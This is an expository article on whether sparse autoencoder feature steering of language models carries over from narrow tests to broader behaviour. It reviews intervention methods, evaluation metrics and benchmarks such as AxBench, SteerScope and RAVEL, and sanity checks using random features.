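# Whether steering with sparse autoencoder features carries over from narrow tasks to broader model behaviour

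## What is feature steering, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Feature steering changes a language model's output by editing its internal activations while it runs. Each edit targets a feature, which is one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers strengthen, weaken or remove a feature and observe how the model's text changes. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers greatly strengthened its feature for the bridge.

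Many tests of feature steering use a narrow task, meaning a fixed prompt format with a short answer that a program can check exactly, such as whether the model continues a sentence with "is" or "are". People who want to use features mostly care about behaviour, meaning dispositions that show across many prompts and in long outputs, such as refusing harmful requests or deferring to whatever the user believes. The question is whether success on the narrow task carries over to the behaviour, and stating it precisely requires some definitions.

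### From activations to features

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every later layer works from the accumulated sum, so a change at one layer can affect everything computed after it. Information flows only forwards through the text, so a token's vector cannot depend on the words that come after it (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, *Steering LLMs?*).

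*Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, gives some reason to expect that a push along the right direction in this stream will do something specific. It found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them out. Finding the right directions is difficult. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypotheses that models represent concepts as directions and that they fit in more concepts than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If so, no single coordinate of the vector has a clean meaning, and some other tool is needed to separate the directions.

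The SAE is that tool. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the residual stream vector at one token and one layer, and z is a much longer list of feature activations, one number per feature. The function σ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Training determines the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. The reconstruction x̂ in the second equation is therefore a constant plus z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the terms equal to zero.

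They are zero because the training objective penalises feature activity as well as the squared distance between x and x̂. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. This sparsity makes the reconstruction imperfect, and the difference, e = x − x̂, is called the reconstruction error. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

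The encoder detects features, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct the model's activations. Training rewards only good reconstruction at one point in the network, so it doesn't test how a decoder direction affects the model's eventual output. The features come without labels, so researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a second language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can then score the description by how well a language model uses it alone to predict the feature's activation on fresh text. Such a label is a claim about when the feature is active, and Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function at all.

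A label can also be wrong about what activates a feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main experiments using Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words like "casket".

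### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention adds the feature's decoder direction d to the residual stream, so x becomes x + s·d, where s is the steering strength. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses this form. It adds the same vector at every token, regardless of how active the feature was there. The SAE only supplies the direction, which is then used like any other steering vector.

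Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value a, leaves the other activations unchanged and runs the decoder on the edited activations. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average value. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, prefers ablation because it "has no strength to tune".

Clamping and ablation raise a question about the error e. If the model continues from the decoder's output alone, it loses everything that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and any change in the text then mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. The usual remedy, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) sets out in its glossary, is to add the error back, so that inserting an SAE without any edit leaves the model's output exactly as it was. The algebra then becomes very simple. Clamping feature i to the value a gives

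x′ = x̂′ + e = x + (a − zᵢ)dᵢ

where x̂′ is the edited reconstruction. All the other features cancel, and so does the error. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) derives the corresponding result for a vision model in which the edit multiplies an activation instead of fixing it: the representation moves along the feature's decoder direction and nowhere else.

Not every study does this. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes passing the decoded, edited vector directly to the next component, and Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define their intervention the same way. With this method, even "clamping" a feature to the value it already had would change the stream.

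For example, suppose a feature's decoder direction d has length 1, its activation is 2 on one token and 0 on the next, and the reconstruction error is kept in place.

| Intervention | Token where the activation is 2 | Next token, where it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | Stream moves by +8d; contribution is now 10d | Stream moves by +10d; contribution is now 10d |
| Add 8 | Stream moves by +8d; contribution is now 10d | Stream moves by +8d; contribution is now 8d |
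| Ablate to zero | Stream moves by −2d; contribution is now 0 | No change |

Clamping to 10 and adding 8 have the same effect on the active token, but on the silent token clamping gives an activation of 10 and adding gives 8. Clamping makes the feature's contribution equal everywhere, so it no longer carries information to later layers about where in the text the concept occurred. Adding keeps the original gap of 2 between the tokens. Ablation to zero changes only tokens where the feature was already active, so it tests whether the model was using the feature. Clamping and adding also show what happens when the direction appears where it normally would not. Ablation to the average combines removal and addition. If the feature's average activation were 0.5, the active token would move by −1.5d and the silent one by +0.5d.

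The choice between adding and clamping can affect how well steering works. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, compared the two on Google's Gemma 2 models, with another language model rating the steered texts from 0 to 2. Adding averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088, though the gap was much smaller on a late layer of the larger model, at 0.140 against 0.120. A finding about clamping a feature is therefore weak evidence about adding its direction, even with the same model and SAE.

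Steering strength is even harder to compare between papers, because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of the highest activation they had observed for the feature, and typically try values between −10 and 10. They found that interesting effects usually needed values outside the natural range, but that about 100 times the maximum made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp to raw values between 100 and 575. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps features to one or two times their average activation on true-positive cases. Ronge and colleagues define clamping as the feature's own output plus that output times a coefficient, so a coefficient of 0 changes nothing. Taken literally, their definition means that a coefficient of 4 would turn the activation of 2 in the table into 10 and leave the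 activation of 0 unchanged.

### Four kinds of transfer

With the interventions in hand, "steering transfers" turns out to cover at least four different claims.

The most modest form of transfer is that a feature has the same effect across the prompts of one task. If it turns "is" into "are" after one subject, it should do so after the next. Even this can depend on small details of the prompt. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that is active on errors in computer code, and clamped it to −5 times its maximum while the model read a Python session containing a bug. The model printed the result that correct code would have given. When they added one more input marker (">>>") to the end of the prompt, the same clamp led the model to rewrite the function without the bug. Both outcomes fit the feature's label, but adding three characters changed what the model did. *Pre-Intervention Prediction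 of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict how stable each feature's effect is across contexts, using statistics that take little compute and are available before any steering.

A stronger claim is that the same feature works across tasks, but the effect that carries over may not be the one its label describes. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". Steering with a negative coefficient reduced the advice about protection in response to a prompt about chemical experiments, as the label would suggest. The same setting also suppressed "exposure" in response to a prompt about photography, where the word has nothing to do with hazards. The effect transferred between topics, but it followed the word rather than the concept of danger. Testing only prompts about danger would not have revealed this.

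Another kind of transfer is from the next token to long free text. Arad and colleagues compute an output score for each feature from one short prompt, "In my experience,". They amplify the feature and measure the next-token probability of the tokens its decoder direction points to. A feature for "hair" had a high score of 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, it turned the opening "She saw" into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. At a higher strength, the model wrote "hair" again and again. A test that looked only at the next token could count both as successes, and might well score the second higher. Long text also has to stay grammatical, stay on the subject and eventually stop, which the next-token test doesn't measure.

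The last claim is that a method for selecting features transfers. Researchers have thousands or millions of features to choose from, so they need a score for deciding which to steer. Ideally, a score that works on narrow tasks would also find good features for steering broader behaviours. Wu and colleagues found that one score did not carry over even from detecting concepts to steering. They picked features by how well their activations separated texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. Compared with relying on the existing labels, this raised the score for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for steering the model to produce the concept did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157.

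Other work suggests the same. On two short prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much ablating it changed the output, against 0.81 for attribution, an estimate that also accounts for how sensitive the output is to the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives an extreme case in which an activation-based score misses the estimated effect entirely because the ablation edits only token positions that the score does not use. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise argues that choosing features by statistical association with a task is not optimal for steering. Scores based on effects look more promising, though their benefits may not fully transfer either. Filtering by output score gave Arad and colleagues large gains on generated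 text, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw only a modest improvement when they built it into a different selection procedure.

Establishing one of these claims does not by itself make the next one likely. A feature could flip the verb after every subject in a test set, but do nothing useful in a translation task and ruin a paragraph at the strength the verb test required. A feature that fails on the narrow task could still affect behaviour, because it could shift the tone of a long answer through many small changes in probability, none large enough to flip a single checked answer. A selection method can also succeed on behaviours even if no feature it picks works on two tasks, because it can pick a new feature each time.

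These distinctions determine how much testing a correction to a model needs. Steering is attractive for such corrections because it edits the model at run time, without retraining, and because Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, sycophancy and bias without specifying those concepts in advance. But a correction has to work on untested prompts and in outputs much longer than the test answers, without changing the model's other abilities. Good internal representations do not guarantee any of this. *Interpretability without actionability* reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct a language model's errors even though the model represented the relevant information almost perfectly.

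Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs against the poor benchmark results, still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production. They see more value in it as a research tool, since steering can confirm that a label names something the feature causes. Ronge and colleagues point out that the field relies on steering both to control models and to check automatically written labels. Checking labels depends on transfer as much as control does. If a feature has its expected effect only in one prompt format, the experiment confirms the label for that format but gives no basis for relying on it elsewhere.

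## How do researchers decide that steering has worked?

Researchers measure steering by anything from the score of one token to the actions of an agent over several turns. Tests of transfer compare results across this range, so a feature can seem to succeed at one level and fail at the next partly because the measure has changed. At every level, researchers need to know whether the intended change happened and how much else changed.

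### Checking a single answer

The narrowest measure is the logit difference. A model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For a verb test, the difference is

LD = logit("are") − logit("is")

and the effect of steering is the LD with the edit minus the LD without it. The ratio of the two probabilities equals e^LD. At an LD of −3, "are" is about a twentieth as likely as "is", and at −1 it is a little over a third as likely. Steering that moves LD from −3 to −1 has had a large effect, even though the model still prefers "is".

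The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model's top answer changes to the intended one. This is closer to what a user would notice, but it depends heavily on the model's initial confidence. A push from −3 to −1 doesn't count as a flip, even though it is twice as large as a push from −0.5 to +0.5, which does. Two tasks can therefore have very different flip rates even when steering affects both equally strongly. Researchers who compare only the two expected answers can also miss a third token that has overtaken both.

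Neither measure shows what else the edit changed, so researchers use a paired test of cause and isolation. For example, they might edit the features that seem to encode a city's country so that the model places Paris in Japan. The cause score is the share of prompts on which the country changes as intended. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes, such as the city's language, on which the answer stays the same.

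Averaging the cause and isolation scores, as RAVEL, a test of facts about entities, does, can hide how an edit fails. An edit with no effect has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which average to 0.5. An edit that replaces every answer about one entity with the corresponding answer about another has a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, which give the same average. The isolation score also covers only the attributes that researchers thought to test.

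### Counting words in free text

Free text has no single correct token, so researchers often search it for words that express the concept. They set this count against a measure of quality, commonly perplexity, which shows how improbable the text is under a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

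*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used measures of this kind to compare several ways of steering. Its framework gives each method an encoder and a decoder. SAEs already have both, and linear probes (classifiers trained on labelled activations) fit once they have a suitable decoder. The framework also includes the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix so that each feature is a vocabulary token, and the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation. Steering vectors and prompting serve as baselines outside the framework.

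The test was deliberately easy. It used ten topics, such as yoga, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly accommodate any of them. An intervention succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the 30 tokens that the model generated. Bhalla and colleagues also recorded the probability of the topic's tokens, which can reveal an effect that happens not to show in the sampled text. Rather than by steering strength, they compared methods by how far the edit moved the activation, relative to the activation's original length:

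edit distance = ‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

The two lenses generally did best among the interpretability methods. They reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while keeping the text within one point of its normal coherence rating. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to succeed reasonably often. The probes did poorly even though they classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

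The low SAE scores have at least two causes besides the features themselves. Bhalla and colleagues did not add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so even the smallest SAE edit moved the activation some distance. They also relied on automatic labels, and one feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead. Their result is good evidence about how well this method works with SAE features chosen by label, but weaker evidence about what the best available feature could do.

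The researchers also tried three broader targets: religious speech, gendered language and French. No interpretability method worked consistently across models and targets. One intervention produced the question "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?" The researchers measured religious speech with a keyword detector, which would presumably count this nonsensical question as a success.

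Perplexity doesn't fully make up for this weakness. If steering works, the new text should be somewhat unlikely under the unsteered model, so high perplexity can mean either damage or success. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that likelihood under the unsteered model was anti-correlated with genuine changes of style. They also found that the usual automatic checks miss a lot of repetition. Those checks flag a text if it is very short, repeats one word at least six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. At one steering strength, the checks flagged none of 96 texts, but only 12 had normal word variety and no repeated five-word phrase. Without steering, 89 of 96 met both conditions.

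### Rating text with another model

A judge score replaces word counts with ratings from a second language model. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues had a judge rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), relates to the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), with S = 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe while researchers steer the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge:

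| Response | C | I | F | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe that works in the bridge naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fluent text about the bridge, with a passing mention of soup | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Fluent text about the bridge, with no soup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good recipe, with no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

With an ordinary mean, a response that ignored the user's request or showed no steering effect would still earn two thirds of the maximum score. The harmonic mean gives either response a zero.

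Each response's score is the harmonic mean of three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, so it can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The SAE average of 0.165 on AxBench therefore means that at most about one response in six had no zero among its three ratings. The order of calculation also matters. If half the responses are rated 2, 0 and 2 and the other half 0, 2 and 2, every response scores 0, but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, which produces a score of 1.2.

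Wu and colleagues tried a single combined rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the request. The instruction rating is still quite lenient because it covers only whether the response is on topic. They tell the judge to ignore how informative the response is, so an on-topic response that gives bad advice could still score 2.

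### How far can judge scores be trusted?

Judges' coherence scores agree fairly well with human ratings. Bhalla and colleagues had people rate 100 outputs from each of four models without knowing the judge's scores, and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.94. The r² values printed beside these correlations are not their squares (0.75 appears beside 0.94), so the exact figures may be unreliable. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and human ratings of steered text, but it used only 50 outputs and one annotator. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), judges agreed with human annotators in 82% of 200 cases about whether steering had made a reasoning strategy more explicit.

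Human and judge ratings can agree much less on social behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared the two on 300 unsteered responses and found a correlation of 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. The sample deliberately included a wide spread of scores, which tends to raise correlations, so the correlation for deference may be even lower in a more typical sample. A study of whether steering makes a model less deferential could therefore have a serious measurement problem regardless of which features it uses.

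Model judges' average scores are more dependable than their single ratings. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), judges from two model families gave the leading method almost identical overall scores, +15.25% and +15.42%, but agreed on only 73.0% of individual comparisons, excluding ties. This supports using judges to rank methods over many responses much more than it supports using them to decide whether one feature worked on five prompts.

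However, averaging cannot remove a bias that affects every rating. *MetaSteer* raises the concern that steering studies often use one model both to generate text and to grade it. AxBench used GPT-4o-mini to write the training examples and to judge the results, which could favour methods that imitate its style. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated these roles in a later benchmark, SteerScope. A DeepSeek model wrote the training texts and steering prompts, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results. Still, no activation-steering method beat prompting's balance of effect and side effects, so a judge's preference for its own writing is unlikely to fully explain why prompting does well.

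### Lost abilities and counted actions

Tests with known answers can detect damage that a judge overlooks. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a description of a behaviour into edits to several SAE features. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, while the models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

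On the smaller model, the judge's behaviour rating rose from 2.78 to 3.34 out of 5, while accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3%. On the larger model, the rating rose from 3.09 to 3.57 and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 73.4%. Asking for the style in the prompt changed behaviour less but did not reduce accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues counted any response without a valid answer tag as wrong, so some of the steered models' errors may have been formatting errors, which would still be a problem for users but wouldn't show that the model had lost the knowledge.

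SteerScope extends tests for side effects to language understanding, mathematics, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. The side effect on each test is the unsteered score minus the steered score, after reversing measures where lower is better. Yang and colleagues rescale eleven of these losses and average them with equal weights. One of their strongest methods raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the larger Gemma model, with an average loss of 0.12. The average helps rank methods, but the same 0.12 could come from slight damage to every ability or severe damage to one, so anyone deciding whether to deploy an edit would need the separate scores. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that the steering direction was entangled with other concepts.

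Researchers can measure steering in agents by counting their actions, without a judge. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a Qwen model through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. The steering vectors combined many SAE features. Yap reported effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data.

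| Strength of the "autonomy" vector | Questions to user per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool calls | d for fewer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% | n/a |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% | −0.76 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | −0.89 |

At strength 5, the agent asks for help least often because it has stopped using tools altogether. Counting only requests for help would make this look like the best setting. Yap avoids this mistake by also reporting the other tool calls and the share of runs with no tool calls.

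Yap also ran a version of the isolation test, measuring how each of five vectors affected all five traits. No vector affected its own trait more than every other trait. For two of the vectors, this result was inevitable because their measures cannot move separately. The autonomy measure is 1 when the agent never asks the user anything, and the deference measure is 1 when it does, so any effect on one is an equal and opposite effect on the other. Yap acknowledges the overlap and bases the claim that the traits share a common disposition on the tool-use and risk measures.

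### Controls

Any of these measures can mislead if researchers choose the steering strength after seeing the scores. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept, and the best of 14 noisy averages will usually look better than it is. They therefore choose the strength on five instructions and report the score on five others. Yang and colleagues choose one strength per method using the same prompts they report scores on, and say that this may inflate the scores somewhat.

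A second risk is that any large enough push would have had the same effect. Researchers test this with random directions or unrelated features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, includes a random feature alongside the chosen one in its refusal tests. For its control, SteerScope shuffles the labels on the training examples and then builds a steering vector as usual, which removes the concept without changing the rest of the procedure.

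The control has to change the model's activations by as much as the steering actually does, which can differ from the nominal strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features from a small Qwen model at strength 500 each. The combined change had a length of about 955, so they compared it with single random directions at strength 1,000 and confirmed that both changed the length and angle of the residual stream by similar amounts. On a recipe prompt, subtracting the three features led the model to fill the recipe with meaningless codes in 4 of 12 outputs, compared with 2 of 400 for the random directions.

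The random directions reduced word variety to 0.65 of its normal level, so a difference between steered and unsteered text is poor evidence that a particular feature matters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three features, matched to the original set for combined length and for the angles between features. None produced the codes in 360 outputs, but all five caused more looping or truncated text than the original set. On a general breakdown score, the original set would have looked the mildest of the six, and only its specific pattern of damage distinguished it from the others.

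Researchers can also match methods by how much they change the model's output. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of next-token probabilities p and q, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

summed over all tokens w, and it equals zero when the two sets are identical. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, adjust each method's strength until it reaches a fixed KL value and then compare the effects on sentiment and truthfulness. They set the strengths on development data and report results on separate test data. They also measure the effect of steering from a version with the sparse features inserted but unedited, so that reconstruction damage doesn't count as steering.

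This comparison shows which method achieves more of the intended change for the same total change in output. However, Kaneko and colleagues note that two edits with the same KL value can still differ in how specific they are and in how they distort the residual stream.

The remaining controls are other ways to get the same behaviour. Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning shows whether it is worth using, and on AxBench both beat SAE steering by a wide margin. A study that compares steering only with a hastily written prompt will overstate steering's value. In SteerScope, prompts written by a language model for each concept raised the concept rating on the smaller Gemma model by 0.96, against 0.77 for a fixed template, and reduced relevance to the instruction by less.

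Researchers can test whether the SAE itself contributes anything by comparing SAE steering with steering by a difference-of-means vector. They average the activations on texts that show the behaviour, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream. This needs labelled examples but no SAE. Yap did not run this comparison, and says that if the simpler vector worked as well, the SAE's contribution would be limited to selecting and interpreting features. The agent results are evidence that activation steering can change an agent's actions, but they don't show whether SAE features made the steering any better.

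## Can features control which entities and facts a model uses?

Names and facts suit narrow tests well because the right answer is usually a single word and researchers can write a second prompt in which the name or fact differs. The second prompt shows what the model should do if an edit works. In two well-known tests, one on names in a sentence and one on facts about cities, SAE features give partial control over one word. In other work, a single feature changes whether a chat model answers a question at all.

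### Swapping a name in a sentence

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research traced how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model, does this. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect which name repeats and where. Their output keeps later heads from attending to the repeated name, so those heads copy the other name to the end of the sentence.

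Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested how well SAE features could edit this process. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two names comes first. A poor SAE score would be hard to interpret by itself, because perhaps no set of directions could edit these attributes cleanly. They therefore built a ceiling first, using labelled prompts. The supervised feature for an attribute value v is

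u(v) = average activation over prompts with value v − average activation over all prompts

The overall average plus three of these features, one per attribute, closely approximates the model's activation. To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, they subtract one feature and add another:

a′ = a − u(Mary) + u(Anna)

They compared the supervised edit with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the new name. Both produced the same next token more than 80% of the time at every stage of the process they tested. So directions that control the attributes exist, and swapping one feature for another is enough to change them.

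They then tried SAEs trained only on IOI prompts and SAEs trained on general web text, as most SAEs used for steering are. For each prompt, a search algorithm picked 2, 4 or 6 features to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the target prompt. The search ignored feature labels and could pick different features each time, so an SAE was not penalised for dividing up the information in an unexpected way.

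Editing features from the SAEs trained on IOI prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. At most stages, the test could not show whether the features controlled the subject, because the unedited model usually gave the target answer anyway. At the one stage where it clearly could, editing the features failed. The SAEs trained on web text did much worse. Any detectable effect often required editing 32 or more features, and such edits could remove nearly everything in the SAE's reconstruction, which is closer to replacing the activation than to steering a feature.

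Many of the features in these SAEs that were active on IOI prompts closely matched a simple description, such as a particular name in a particular position. But SAE training can miss a signal that the model relies on. In one attention head, removing either the subject or the indirect object changed the logit difference by about 0.5, yet the SAEs reliably learned features for individual indirect objects and very few for individual subjects. The indirect-object directions were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs learned more subject features. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, SAEs can learn a slightly larger signal and miss one that affects the output just as much.

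Conversely, the SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more features, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Steering any one of these features would probably work on only some prompts.

Makelov and colleagues studied one task in one small model and did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. Their search also minimised the distance between activations rather than optimising the change in output, so better edits may exist. Still, supervised features allowed clean edits to the same model's activations, so most of the shortfall comes from the SAEs and the search.

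### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), the test that averages cause and isolation scores, applies a similar idea to facts such as which country Paris is in. It uses an interchange intervention, which replaces features' values with the ones they take on a different input. Researchers run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record its feature values at the token "Tokyo". They then run it on a prompt about Paris and copy some of those values in at the token "Paris". They don't need to choose a steering strength, because each copied value is one that the feature takes on real text.

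The harder problem is deciding which features to copy. RAVEL tests of SAEs usually learn a mask, with one weight w for each feature:

f = (1 − w) · f(Paris) + w · f(Tokyo), where w = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

Training adjusts the number m for each feature until the model gives the desired answers, while gradually lowering the temperature T. As T falls, every weight moves towards 0 (keep the Paris value) or 1 (use the Tokyo value). Although the SAE learned its features without labels, training the mask requires labelled examples of the exact task. A RAVEL score therefore measures the SAE together with a supervised selection procedure that has no limit on how many features it can choose.

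In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether four public SAEs could separate a city's country from its continent. They used 40 cities for which the model knew both facts, which gave 1,600 swaps for each fact. The training and test swaps came from the same cities to give the SAEs the best chance. They compared the SAEs with two reference points. The lower one applied the same kind of mask used on the SAE features to the model's individual neurons, here the coordinates of the residual stream. The upper one was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn a rotation of the activation space that puts the two facts in separate coordinates.

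The table gives the percentage of correct answers at layer 1.

| Units edited | Country edit: country changes | Country edit: continent stays | Continent edit: continent changes | Continent edit: country stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Better of two Apollo Research SAEs | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |
| Joseph Bloom's SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |

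The average of each pair is about 95 for DAS and about 72 for both neurons and the OpenAI SAE. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the best SAE matched neurons but did not beat them.

The neurons and the best SAE tied, but both may have barely separated a city's country from its continent. The mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and only 12% to change the continent. Swapping everything would nearly always change the country, but would leave the continent correct only when the two cities share one. Swapping nothing would always preserve the country, but the continent would count as changed only when the two cities already share one. If about half of the city pairs share a continent, both of these trivial edits score roughly 75.

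Some of the other SAEs removed knowledge from the model even before any features were edited, because the experiment passed the SAE's reconstruction to the model without adding back the reconstruction error. With Bloom's SAE at layer 1, the model lost about half of its knowledge of the cities from reconstruction alone. That SAE's low score is therefore weak evidence about whether its features could edit facts if the error were added back.

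Results on newer models look better. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a RAVEL test with the same kind of learned mask. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran this test five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. The cause score averaged 0.676, meaning that about two thirds of the intended changes succeeded. Together with the average overall score of 0.706, this implies an isolation score of about 0.74, meaning that about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same changed.

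Across the five runs, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, but the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Because the overall score is the average of cause and isolation, isolation must have fallen by about as much as cause rose. The runs seem to differ in how they balance changing the target fact against protecting the others. Chanin calculates that when researchers test two SAEs once each, a difference in cause score is likely to be real only if it is at least 0.075, compared with 0.004 for the overall score. A single run is therefore a less reliable measure of whether an edit works than of the overall score.

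How well an SAE preserves a model's predictions is a poor guide to how well it edits facts. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained end to end, whose training also takes the model's final output into account. The end-to-end SAEs preserved next-token prediction about as well as the ordinary ones but scored notably lower on RAVEL. A short extra round of training raised the RAVEL scores of one common SAE design and lowered those of another.

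Researchers also cannot directly check whether a high RAVEL score means that an SAE has found the model's own features. Chanin checked several other SAE tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, and found that some ranked SAEs inaccurately. RAVEL cannot be checked this way because it requires a real language model to edit.

### Do random features edit facts just as well?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) challenged this whole family of tests. The researchers trained SAEs with one part restricted to random values. If RAVEL scores depend on learned features, these restricted SAEs should do much worse than fully trained ones. The abstract reports that they scored 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

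That match comes from the mildest restriction, called a soft-frozen decoder. Each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives RAVEL scores for one common SAE design, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
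| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

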